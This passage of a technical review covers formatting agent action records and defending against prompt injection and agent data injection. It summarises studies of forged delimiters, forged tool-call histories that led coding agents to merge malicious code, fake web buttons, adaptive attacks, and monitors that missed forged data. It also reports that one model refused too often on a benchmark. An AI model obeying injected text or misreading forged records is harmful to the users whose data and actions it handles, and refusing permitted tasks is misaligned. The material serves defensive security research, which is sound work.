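{"type":"tool_use","id":"c2","name":"open_email","input":{"id":41}}
{"type":"tool_result","tool_use_id":"c2",
 "content":"{\"source\":\"internal_email\",\"from\":\"dana@firm.example\",
 \"body\":\"Could you send me the March invoice?\"}"}

{"type":"tool_use","id":"c3","name":"send_email",
 "input":{"to":"dana@firm.example","attach":"march.pdf"}}
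{"type":"tool_result","tool_use_id":"c3","content":"{\"sent\":true}"}
```

The lengths below leave out line breaks and indentation, and for the native blocks they also leave out the messages around them.

| Form | Characters | What it tells the model about authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 148 | Everything is in the assistant's voice, including what Dana asked for |
| JSON records | 523 | Dana's words have their own field and a label, but the model has to infer that the calls were its own |
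| Native blocks | 553 | The model's calls and the tools' results are in separate blocks, in a format the provider trained it on |

The prose version is much shorter partly because it leaves out the times, the address and Dana's exact words. It also omits where a claim came from. If Dana's email had said that the accounts department had a new address, the prose might state this as fact without mentioning the email.

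The backslashes in the native blocks appear because each result is a JSON object stored as a string inside another JSON object. Developers can easily encode a value one time too many or too few. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to a widely used library for running open models, warns that OpenAI's interface represents tool calls as a JSON string, while the library expects a Python dictionary. Passing the string can cause errors or "strange model behavior".

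### Effects on task performance

The JSON records are about three and a half times as long as the prose, so developers will want to know whether the structure helps the agent do its job. The best support comes from Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, who built a memory for lessons that agents learn from past tasks. After each task, a verifier model scores the attempt from 1 to 5 on four criteria, such as whether the agent completed the task and whether the evidence supports its account. For an ordinary attempt, the reward is

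$$R = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{v=1}^{5} p_j(v)\,\frac{v-1}{4}$$

where $p_j(v)$ is the probability that the verifier gives score v on criterion j. R therefore runs from 0 to 1. The harness stores it with each lesson, along with a confidence value, a label (success, failure or uncertain) and the time of the check. A lesson becomes active only if R is at least 0.70 and the confidence is at least 0.60. Failures can still be useful, and the system stores some of them as warnings about what to avoid.

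Wang and colleagues tested four models on four sets of web, terminal and programming tasks. MemGuard had the highest success rate and needed the fewest steps in all 16 combinations of model and task set. Its success rate was up to 7.9 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier method on one set of web tasks, and 2.4 to 3.5 points higher on terminal and programming tasks. They also tested a version that used the verifier to choose lessons but discarded its scores. This version did worse than the full system in every combination, so keeping the scores in the record helped.

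But it was mostly the harness that used those scores, to decide which lessons to retrieve, merge or archive. The experiment supports storing typed fields, but it didn't compare the same memory written as JSON and as prose, so it provides little evidence about which syntax the model should see. A developer could store records as JSON, filter them by their fields, and show the model a shorter version of the ones that remain.

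### How native messages reach the model

Native messages also become tokens in a single sequence, though they look like a separate channel for tool results. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a template converts the list of messages into text, with control tokens that mark where each message begins and who sent it. Two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different control tokens, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

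OpenAI has published harmony, the format its open-weight gpt-oss models use. In this format, the model's call for the example search would start with a reserved token that opens a message, followed by a header with the assistant's role and the tool's name, the arguments as JSON, and a token that signals a call. The harness would then add a message with the tool's name as its role and the list of email numbers as its text. Other models write calls differently. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)*, Qwen models put JSON between tags, and Llama 4 uses Python list syntax.

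A native message is also marked-up text, but it has two advantages over a developer's own JSON. The model's tool-use training used the native format throughout, and the reserved tokens are separate entries in the model's vocabulary. An email that spells out a reserved token's name should therefore reach the model as ordinary characters. If the software that prepares the input doesn't ensure this, an attacker can forge a message boundary.

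### Which message should carry a record

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions partly by the message they arrive in (OpenAI, 2025). System messages rank above developer messages, which rank above user messages. Assistant and tool messages have no authority by default. Text in quotation marks, JSON, XML or YAML also has none by default, whichever message it is in, and the model must treat any instructions there as information. OpenAI strongly advises developers to put untrusted data in a dedicated `untrusted_text` block if they can, and otherwise in JSON, XML or YAML. It acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

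Under OpenAI's rules, encoding matters most in a user message, where plain text can count as a request from the user but the same text in JSON has no authority. One of Zep's code samples for OpenAI's interface inserts stored memory into a user message after a short heading, without encoding it. Converting the memory to JSON first would fit the rules better.

A developer can give quoted text some authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant receives a customer's stored preferences in quotation marks, and the developer tells it to use them only for style. The preferences include a thank-you line in every reply and any shipping discount the customer requests. In the correct reply, the assistant thanks the customer but refuses to give free shipping. The email assistant could treat an employee's saved preferences the same way.

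The user's task can also give authority to tool outputs. OpenAI tells the model to follow instructions in them if the user clearly intended that and the risk is low, to ignore unrelated instructions, and to ask when serious side effects are possible. By this standard, the assistant was right to send Dana the invoice, since the employee had asked it to deal with the mail. It should not follow the stranger's request, because doing so would break the developer's rule.

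Anthropic tells developers to put third-party content only in tool results, never in system prompts or plain user text, because Claude is trained to be sceptical of instructions in tool results. The result should also name the content's source, such as an email from an unknown sender. Developers should not put their own instructions in tool results, since Claude may ignore them or flag them as an attack. If the harness reminds the assistant of the invoice rule after each email, it should put the reminder in a later message, not in the record.

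Zep compares where the main providers expect each kind of text:

| Interface | Developer's instructions | Memory that the model requested through a tool | Memory that the harness adds unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses | `instructions` or a developer message | `function_call_output` | User message |
| Anthropic Messages | `system` | `tool_result` | User message that presents it as data, if a tool call isn't possible |
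| Google Gemini | `system_instruction` | `functionResponse` | Ordinary user content |

The email assistant took its three actions in the current session, so the harness already has the real calls and results and can leave them where they are. For last week's records, the harness can give the assistant a memory search tool, so that the records arrive as a real tool result. Zep advises against inventing a tool result for memory that the model never requested. But a voice agent may not have time for an extra call. In that case, if the model is Claude, Zep accepts putting the memory in a user message as a weaker substitute.

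The guidance is less consistent about actions that appear as the model's own earlier messages. The Model Spec gives no authority to either assistant or tool messages, but OpenAI's harmony guide ranks assistant messages above tool messages. Pillar Security, a security company, claims that models treat assistant messages as their own past thoughts and are more likely to act on them. In its example, an agent reads a compromised web page and repeats a false approval from the page in its next message. The harness saves that message to memory, and a later check accepts the approval as real.

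The example is plausible, but Pillar Security gives no measurements for the claim. A controlled test would show a model the same action once as its own tool call and once as quoted JSON, and compare what it does next. In the meantime, developers should put only text that the model generated into assistant messages, though even this text may repeat something a stranger wrote.

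## Whether models treat marked text as data

The email assistant's record labels the stranger's message `outside_email`, and a provider's native format would also put it in a tool result. Either mark helps only if it makes the model less likely to obey the text inside, which depends on how strong the marking is.

The weakest marking is an ordinary text tag, such as XML tags or the quotation marks around a JSON string. The developer tells the model that everything between the tags is data and relies on the model to treat it that way. An outsider can type the same tags, and even if the harness escapes them, the model may still treat the escaped versions as a boundary.

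Reserved tokens, which the providers' native formats use, are harder to fake than markers written as ordinary text. If the software that prepares the input keeps these tokens out of untrusted text, whoever wrote that text can't close the data section and open a new one. But the model still has to learn to treat what's inside the section as data.

Training can teach a model to treat marked text as data. The trainer puts extra instructions in the data section of many examples and favours answers that ignore them. This should work even against a stranger who simply asks for the invoices without trying to forge a boundary. Unlike adding tags, which any developer can do, this training requires access to the model's weights.

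### Early results from 2024

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested marking text without training the models for it. They generated 1,000 documents that each told the model to reply with a single keyword, then asked OpenAI's models of the time to summarise the documents or answer questions about them. GPT-3.5-Turbo obeyed the instruction in about 60% of the documents. Warning it about such instructions barely lowered that rate, but adding delimiters around the document roughly halved it.

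Hines and colleagues also tried changing the text itself. Datamarking, which replaces every space with an unusual character, cut the rate to about 3% for summaries and 8% for questions. Encoding converts the document to base64, a random-looking string of letters and digits that the model decodes as it reads. This cut the rate to 0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did much worse on ordinary language tasks with encoded text, so they recommended encoding only for the most capable models, such as GPT-4. They advised against using delimiters alone, because an attacker who learned the system prompt could insert matching ones. JSON resembles their delimiters more than their encoding, since it leaves most sentences as the sender wrote them.

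In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) combined reserved tokens with training. Their software puts reserved tokens before the instruction, the data and the response, and deletes the names of those tokens from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one name can join the text on either side into a new one. They trained two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added a second instruction to every example that came with data, sometimes after a fake response that made the first task look finished. The correct answer was always a response to the first instruction alone.

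A fake response with the real delimiters succeeded 96% of the time against the undefended Llama model and never against the StruQ version. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against either model trained with StruQ, and the training hardly changed their utility.

Further tests showed that most of the protection came from training and filtering. Putting quotation marks around the data, without any training, reduced the 96% only to 85%. With training, ordinary text delimiters did as well as reserved tokens, at 1%, provided the software filtered the delimiters out of the data. Training also stopped attacks that used near copies of the delimiters, such as versions with a hash mark missing, which a filter for exact matches would miss. *LocalAlign* (2026), a paper on a later training method, includes a harder version of this test, with fake delimiters built from the numerical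 form that tokens take inside the model.

StruQ did much worse against automatically optimised attacks. Injections that a second language model repeatedly rewrote succeeded in 9% of tests on Llama and 36% on Mistral. An attack that used the target model's gradients to find an effective string of characters succeeded in 58% of tests on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

### Attacks tuned to the defence

An adaptive attack targets the particular defence under test. The attacker tries some text, scores the defended model's response, revises the text and tries again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way, including three that rely on marking.

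| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| StruQ | 2% or less for handwritten attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

Meta-SecAlign is a model trained to ignore instructions that appear in a separate message role reserved for data. The tests of Spotlighting and Meta-SecAlign used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks. In the StruQ test, the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase. Many of the successful attacks on the trained defences imitated a system message. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting.

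The paper describes Spotlighting as a delimiter method, so its figure may not apply to encoding. But a developer who wraps action records in tags should take the figure seriously. Testing with fixed attacks can make a defence look much better than it is, because the attacker can't adapt to it. A defender can also train on examples similar to those attacks, as the makers of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign did.

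### Style and tags

Models seem to identify the source of a passage more by its style than by its tags. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical web text in the tags for five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's reasoning and its reply. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same in every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

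They applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. With the correct tags, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with no tags and 85% with user tags around the entire conversation. The model apparently identified its reasoning by the style, regardless of the tags.

This confusion also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. In another experiment, a web page containing forged reasoning in the model's own style got agents to upload a secret file in 56% to 70% of attempts. In chat tests, the success rate of similar forgeries fell from 61% to 10% when a second model reworded them to remove the style but keep the argument.

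These results support part of Pillar Security's claim that models trust text they believe to be their own thoughts, although the forgeries were in user messages and tool results, not assistant messages. They also suggest that an email's tone can weaken the effect of the `outside_email` label, so a model may trust a stranger more than the label should allow if the stranger writes like the employee.

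### Training against stronger attacks

Meta-SecAlign learned from pairs of answers to the same injected input. One answer did the user's task and the other obeyed the injection. Training made the first more likely relative to the second, but it also kept the model close to its original version so that it wouldn't lose ability. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, argue that this held back security, because the original version was vulnerable. (The first author also led the work on StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.)

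SecPO instead compares the model with what the original version would have done without the injection. The trainers know this because they add the injections themselves. Training tries to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(a) - g(b)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where } g(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x')}{P_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x'$ and $x$ are the input with and without the injection, a is the answer that does the user's task, and b is the answer that obeys the attacker. $P$ is the probability under the model in training and $P_0$ the probability under the original model, so g(y) compares how likely the two models are to give answer y. The constant β sets how closely the model in training must stay to the original, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Meta-SecAlign's formula is the same except that the denominator also uses $x'$. This change gives more weight to examples where the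 injection had shifted the original model towards the attacker's answer.

The researchers also trained on harder attacks. For each example, one language model proposed eight injections, the model in training answered them, and a third model scored the answers. After 30 rounds, the best of the 240 injections went into the training data. They did this with a small Llama model and then reused the injections to train a larger open model, Qwen3.6-27B:

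| Measure | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts per task | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP-Bench, strong fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| Utility on AgentDyn, where data should change the agent's next step | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

Both changes helped. In a separate adaptive test on simple instructions, attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 93.7% of the time. The rate fell to 60.9% after adding the harder attacks, and to 13.3% after changing the formula as well.

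This is a large improvement, and the adaptive test was severe because one success in 800 attempts counted against the model. But the 8.8% is seven successes in 80 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 17%. The AgentDojo tests also used a prompting defence that repeats the user's request, so training wasn't the only protection. The average successful attack cost $34.90, which someone who wanted a company's invoices could easily afford. An attacker couldn't send the assistant 800 emails unnoticed, but could test attacks on another copy of the model first.

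Chen, Peng and colleagues say their results weaken the view that developers can't rely on a model to be secure. Some attackers still succeeded, so the results don't refute the conjecture in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* that persistent attackers will always get past such defences.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of attack. *SecOPD* (2026) describes training that gives feedback on each token, encouraging those that fit the user's task and suppressing those that appear only because of the injection. It claims that the strongest adaptive attack succeeds about a tenth as often as it does against the previous best defence. When the SecPO researchers tested this method, one adaptive attack succeeded 9.0% of the time and another 86.7%. They turned off the model's reasoning in both tests, which may understate SecOPD's strength because it is a method for reasoning models.

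Most of the attacks that still beat SecPO presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a user asked the agent to repair a programming environment. A file in the project listed unrelated code as a requirement, and the agent wrote and ran it. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

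SecPO teaches the model to ignore all instructions in data, but the model can still use facts it finds there. In one shopping task, it read that a pair of shoes had a low rating and bought a better pair, as the user had asked. But an assistant that ignored every instruction in data would also ignore Dana's request for the March invoice. The researchers consider it an open problem to make a model follow such instructions only when they are consistent with the user's request. Models can also be too cautious. On AgentDyn, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, and the researchers attribute much of Claude's lower score to excessive refusals. Learning to ignore instructions also does not address agent data injection, which may involve no instructions.

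### Instructions that take effect later

Action records keep a stranger's text in the context long after the assistant first reads it. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tested injected instructions to act only after a later event, such as the user saying thanks. It used 896 pairs of attacks, each with an immediate and a delayed version that had the same goal and appeared in the same document. On average, the models tested carried out 2.4% of the immediate attacks and 16.5% of the delayed ones.

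A model with SecAlign training resisted all the immediate attacks but carried out 11.8% of the delayed ones, always at the turn when the condition came true. By then the hostile text was in the conversation history. So even if few attacks succeed when the assistant opens an email, the record of that email may still do harm later. This is another reason to store long results by reference. The stranger's condition would then not be in the context when the user says thanks, unless the assistant had reopened the message.

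### JSON summaries and separate agents in OpenClaw

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, come closest to testing JSON by itself. They used attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. They ran 22,899 distinct attacks that had succeeded in the challenge against a single OpenClaw agent using gpt-5-mini, and 649 (2.83%) worked. They then tested three defences against those 649.

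In the first, the agent summarised the emails as JSON, with fields for the sender, subject, body summary and action items. In the second, a reader agent summarised the emails but couldn't send any, while an actor agent could send email but saw only the summary. The third defence had both the two agents and the JSON summary. The numbers of successful attacks were:

| Scenario | Attacks | JSON alone | Two agents alone | Both |
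|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 emails | 149 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 emails | 211 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 emails with a retrieval system | 116 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with theft of a budget figure | 173 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 649 | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 |

With both defences in place, injected content still reached 63.7% of the summaries, but the actor never carried out an attack. A simple program produced that figure by checking the summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common attack phrases. It only logged matches, so it can't be the reason the attacks failed. The figure is probably rough, because the program could flag a harmless address or miss a reworded instruction. Cheng and Tsao suggest that the summaries removed the persuasive framing that made the attacks work. That would fit the rewording experiment by Ye and colleagues, but it would also mean that the rewriting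 protected the actor as much as the JSON did.

The 100% baseline is less informative than it looks, because Cheng and Tsao chose the 649 attacks for having succeeded once. Models vary from run to run, so some of those attacks would probably have failed on a second try with no defence at all. If attack i succeeds with probability $p_i$ on any one run, the share of selected attacks that we should expect to succeed again is about

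$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

where the sums cover all 22,899 attacks. If each attack either always works or never does, the share is 100%. If all the attacks have the same chance, it is only 2.83%, or about 18 of the 649. The real figure must be somewhere between these extremes, and without a second baseline run nobody can tell how much of the fall from 649 to 92 came from JSON.

The comparison between the defences is sounder because all three faced the same 649 attacks after the selection. Run-to-run variation is very unlikely to explain the difference between 92 and 2 successful attacks. The difference between 2 and 0 is too small to support a conclusion, because if the true success rate were 2 in 649, another run would produce no successes about 13% of the time.

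Cheng and Tsao ran no adaptive attacks. The challenge's participants had written their attacks for older models, without knowing about the JSON summaries or the second agent. Cheng and Tsao also give no utility figures, so the two-agent design might have prevented some legitimate work. They work for Trend Micro, which sells security products, and independent researchers would need to try to break the design before anyone could rely on the zero. They go too far in claiming that the design holds however convincing an injection is, because although the reader can't send email, the actor can, and it reads text that a stranger has influenced.

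### From email summaries to action records

The JSON in this experiment was a summary the agent wrote after reading the original emails, whereas an action record keeps the sender's exact words in its `result` field. The experiment therefore didn't test whether putting untrusted text in JSON makes a model less likely to obey that text. It also included no records of past tool calls, so it can't show whether a model treats them as history. JSON summaries appeared to stop 86% of attacks, but this isn't a reason to expect the same from action records.

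It shows that hostile text can pass through a valid schema in a free-text field. It also gives good reason to think that removing the send function from the agent that reads strangers' mail protects far more than changing the format does. The email assistant is vulnerable in both respects because it reads the stranger's original words and can send invoices.

Researchers could measure the effect of the record format by giving a model the same history as prose, JSON and native tool messages, with the same hostile email in each. They would need to run every version several times, including the undefended one, and let the attacker adapt to each format.

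Meanwhile, the company could split the assistant into a reader and an actor, and let the reader pass the actor only typed values. Dana's request would reach the actor as an invoice number and her entry in the company address list. The stranger has no entry, so the reader couldn't name him as a recipient even if it obeyed him completely. He might still trick the reader into having an invoice sent to the wrong colleague, and the actor couldn't answer a request that didn't fit the fields.

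## How attackers can forge the structure of a record

The stranger can write one email that looks like two, with Dana's address as the sender of the second. He doesn't have to give the assistant any instructions. If the assistant believes the second email is real, it will treat that email like any other message from Dana, and the assistant will seem to the employee to be doing its job.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) named this kind of attack in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. In an agent data injection, the model keeps working on the user's task but mistakes untrusted text for trusted data. Their attack worked on ChatGPT and Claude with email tools connected. When the user asked who had sent a message, the assistant named a person the attacker had chosen.

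### Two ways to misread the same text

Choi and colleagues divide the data in an agent's context into a trusted part, $D_T$, which the tools or the harness generate, and an untrusted part, $D_U$, which outsiders can control. A single action record contains both. When the assistant opens the stranger's email, the field names, the tool name and the `source` label belong to $D_T$, while the subject and body belong to $D_U$.

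The attacker places some text, $D_A$, inside the untrusted part, which gives $D_U \| D_A$. If I stands for the instructions from the developer and the user, a successful instruction injection satisfies

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

and a successful agent data injection satisfies

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

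where ≈ means that the model produces almost the same output. The left sides are identical, because in both attacks the stranger's words are in the body of his email. In an instruction injection, the model responds as if the developer or the employee had written those words. In an agent data injection, it responds as if they had come from the mail server or the harness.

Training a model to ignore instructions in data addresses only the first formula, because a model that refuses every request in the body of an email may still misjudge where the body ends.

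### Why escaping may not be enough

The harness escapes the quotation marks in the stranger's email, so a parser finds one email with one sender. But the model has to infer the boundaries from how the text looks, and an escaped quotation mark looks much like an unescaped one. The model can't simply learn to ignore escaped marks, because they also separate real fields when one JSON object is stored as a string inside another.

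In SQL injection, the attacker has to use the exact character that the database treats as a boundary. Choi and colleagues found that a rough imitation can be enough for a language model, and they call this technique probabilistic delimiter injection. In their JSON tests on GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped double quotes, 43.3% with curly quotes, and 38.8% with dollar signs, which have no structural role in JSON.

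Escaping can still reduce some attacks. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tested forged message boundaries on older models, with and without HTML escaping. With GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, escaping cut the success rate of markers in the style of Meta's Llama 3 from 56% to 12%, but the rate for XML tags fell only from 94% to 75%. Markers made of a word and a colon contain nothing to escape, and they succeeded every time with or without it.

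### Tests on six models

Choi and colleagues wrote 157 test cases. In 112 of them, the model received JSON such as emails, calendar events or comments on GitHub, a site for software projects. The other 45 used the text format that web agents use to describe a page. The model had to report a particular field, such as the author of a comment, or answer a question about the whole response, such as how many events it contained. An attack succeeded if the attacker's data appeared in the answer.

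They also tested two defences that change the record. The first, randomisation, adds six random characters to the end of every field name and uses an extra prompt to instruct the model to trust only names with that ending. On web pages, it replaces the usual element numbers with random identifiers. The second strips quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields.

The ranges below cover all six models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

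| Defence | Attack success, JSON | Utility, JSON | Attack success, web pages | Utility, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3–43.3% | 81.2–84.8% | 33.3–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Random names, attacker makes no guess | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 0% | 97.8–100% |
| Random names, attacker guesses correctly | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 60.0–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Delimiters stripped | 0–3.0% | 67.9–72.3% | 0–26.7% | 67.2–80.6% |

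A larger model was not always safer. On JSON, the attacks succeeded slightly more often against GPT-5.2 than against GPT-5-mini. On web pages, they succeeded every time against both GPT models and a third of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The web attacks could use the real delimiters because web agents don't escape them in a page's text. Choi and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, all of which number the elements on a page in order. An attacker can therefore predict the number of the real "Buy Now" button and give it to a fake "Read More" button in a product review. When the model selects the fake button, the harness looks up the number and buys the product. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which gives elements random identifiers.

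Stripping delimiters stopped most of the attacks, but it also damaged web addresses, file paths and other text the model needed. Utility on JSON fell by about 10 to 17 percentage points. The email assistant would have trouble with any message containing a link.

Random names reduced utility much less. Utility on JSON hardly changed for the GPT and Gemini models, but it fell by 7.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Oddly, the attacks on JSON still failed when the attacker knew the right suffix. The extra prompt may have made the models more careful about structure in general, in which case the suffix explains only part of the protection. The suffix clearly mattered on web pages, where attacks worked again when the attacker guessed it correctly.

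Attackers also need to know the record's format. They succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time when they forged a complete JSON object, but only 11.8% to 20.0% of the time when they used loose fields that didn't form a valid structure. Keeping the format secret is a poor defence, though, because an attacker can read the code of an open-source agent, run a closed one locally and inspect its traffic, or persuade the model to reveal a format that exists only on the provider's servers. A random suffix is harder to learn because the harness can change it for every session.

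### A forged history of tool calls

A coding agent can review a proposed change to a software project and merge it if the code looks safe. It normally makes one call to read the author's description and another to fetch the code. Choi and colleagues wrote a description that imitated the record of the second call, with harmless code as its result. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all treated the imitation as a call they had already made. They reviewed the harmless code and then moved to merge the real code, which was malicious.

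This attacks action records directly. An agent uses them to tell which steps it has completed and what it found, and here a stranger supplied both the step and the finding. The log contains only one call, with the stranger's text as its result, but the model misreads that text as containing a second call. Because the stored log hasn't been altered, it still satisfies an append-only rule and its HMAC tag is still valid.

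In the email example, the stranger could forge a record of a search of the company address list, with his own address among the results. If the assistant were responsible for checking addresses, it might then send him an invoice. But in the allocation described earlier, the harness checks the real list before each send, and no email can affect that check.

Developers can protect other steps in the same way. For example, the harness could refuse a merge unless its own log contains a call that fetched the current version of the code. The model might still review the code badly, but it would have received the real code.

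Models may also be especially ready to act on what looks like the result of their own actions. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, gave coding agents identical hostile text in three different places:

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A static file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log from the running software | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message returned by a service the agent had called | 93.3% | 97.8% |

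The text contained instructions, and in the third case it really was the result of a call. The experiment therefore shows how much an attacker might gain by forging such a result, but not how easily the attacker could do so.

Other researchers have described the technique. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, lists fake tool results as one way to disguise where a text came from. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which describes an automated system for finding attacks, reports that a fabricated history of tool calls worked on GPT-5 in one coding sample.

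Human approval was a weak safeguard in these cases. All three coding agents asked the developer to confirm the merge, but Claude Code's request didn't show the code or explain the review. The developer could read the agent's reasoning, but that reasoning was based on the forged record and made the merge look safe. A harness should fill in approval requests from its own log. For an email, the request would show the sender and the `source` label that the harness recorded, even if the model had named a different sender.

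### Defences in a working agent

Choi and colleagues also tested whole agents running on GPT-5.2. They used 96 user tasks from AgentDojo and changed its tool results to JSON. With no added defence, the benchmark's 935 instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time, while the 108 agent data injections the researchers added succeeded 49.1% of the time.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because AgentDojo's fixed attacks have been public since 2024, while the researchers wrote the other 108 for this study. Still, a model that resisted almost all of AgentDojo's attacks failed against 53 of the new ones.

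Defences that look for hostile instructions made little difference. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that screens incoming text, caught 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections. Meta's AlignmentCheck, which uses a model to judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a human, but it identified the forged data as the problem in only one of them. The agent's actions did fit the request, so this check had little to detect.

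Defences that changed the field names or restricted the agent's actions did better:

| Defence | Success of agent data injection | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict data-flow tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Progent checks every tool call against a policy that limits which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. For example, a policy could allow invoices to go only to addresses on the company list. This check works regardless of who the model thinks wrote an email, but only for the arguments that the policy covers. The example policy would still allow the assistant to send an invoice to the wrong colleague. Progent stopped seven more attacks than random suffixes did, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the suffixes need no policy.

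CaMeL resembles the reader and actor from the previous section. One model plans the tool calls, and a "quarantined" model extracts values from untrusted text. With this division alone, 25.0% of the attacks still succeeded, because the forged delimiters led the quarantined model to extract the wrong values. The reader in the email assistant has the same weakness: it could pass on Dana's entry number as the sender of an email that Dana never wrote, and the actor would receive a valid number.

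CaMeL's full version also tracks where each value came from and checks this before the agent uses it. In the normal setting, 23.1% of attacks still succeeded. The researchers traced this to a bug that removed the source label from values the quarantined model had extracted. The strict setting also tracks indirect influence, such as when untrusted data determines which step the agent takes next. It stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent completed only 35 of the 96 tasks, compared with 83 without an added defence.

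Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar drawback using a separate benchmark in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*. They studied attacks in which outside text changes an argument of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, while the agent still performs the action the user wanted. The attacker doesn't need to forge delimiters. In the email example, the stranger could claim that the accounts department has a new address.

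With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, these attacks succeeded in 93.06% of 144 cases without a defence and in 69.44% with Spotlighting. CaMeL reduced the rate to 0.69%, or one case, but utility fell from 90.28% to 43.75%.

Wang and colleagues propose a less restrictive system called AuthorityFlow. Before it examines a tool call, it uses the user's request to decide which fields may determine which arguments. It then traces each argument to the text that supports it and blocks the call if that text isn't allowed to determine the argument. Attacks succeeded 9.03% of the time, and utility was 82.64%. But blocking a bad call doesn't finish the task. When an attack was present, the agent completed 27.08% of the tasks. Adding a step that repaired the arguments raised this to 58.33%.

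### What a random suffix protects

With a random suffix, the record of the stranger's email might look like this, with the body left out:

```
{"step_q7m2xd":4,"tool_q7m2xd":"open_email","args_q7m2xd":{"id_q7m2xd":42},
 "status_q7m2xd":"ok","source_q7m2xd":"outside_email",
 "result_q7m2xd":{"from_q7m2xd":"stranger@mail.example","body_q7m2xd":"..."}}
```

The stranger can still write a body that looks like a second email from Dana. But he has to write it before the harness chooses the suffix, so he can only name his field `from` or guess the suffix. If the suffix is six random lowercase letters and digits, a guess has about a 1 in 2.2 billion chance of being right. When the employee asks who sent message 42, the assistant looks for `from_q7m2xd` and finds the stranger's address.

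Now suppose the employee asks how much the company owes its suppliers. A billing tool returns three bills, for 900, 1,250 and 400, each with a note from the supplier. One supplier has written a note that looks like a fourth bill, for 5,000. The harness adds the suffix to the real field names, and the forged bill doesn't have it. The correct total is 2,550, but the assistant may add up everything that looks like a bill and answer 7,550.

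The attacks that succeeded despite the suffix followed this pattern. A question about one named field leads the model to the name the attacker can't reproduce. But when the model goes through a whole list, the answer doesn't depend on any particular name, and GPT-5.2 included forged entries with the wrong suffixes.

The developer can avoid the problem by having ordinary code calculate the total. The harness would parse the list, find three bills and give the assistant 2,550 as a number. Code can also handle counting, sorting and filtering. But it can't summarise a list of comments, so the model would still have to read every entry and might include a forged one in its summary.

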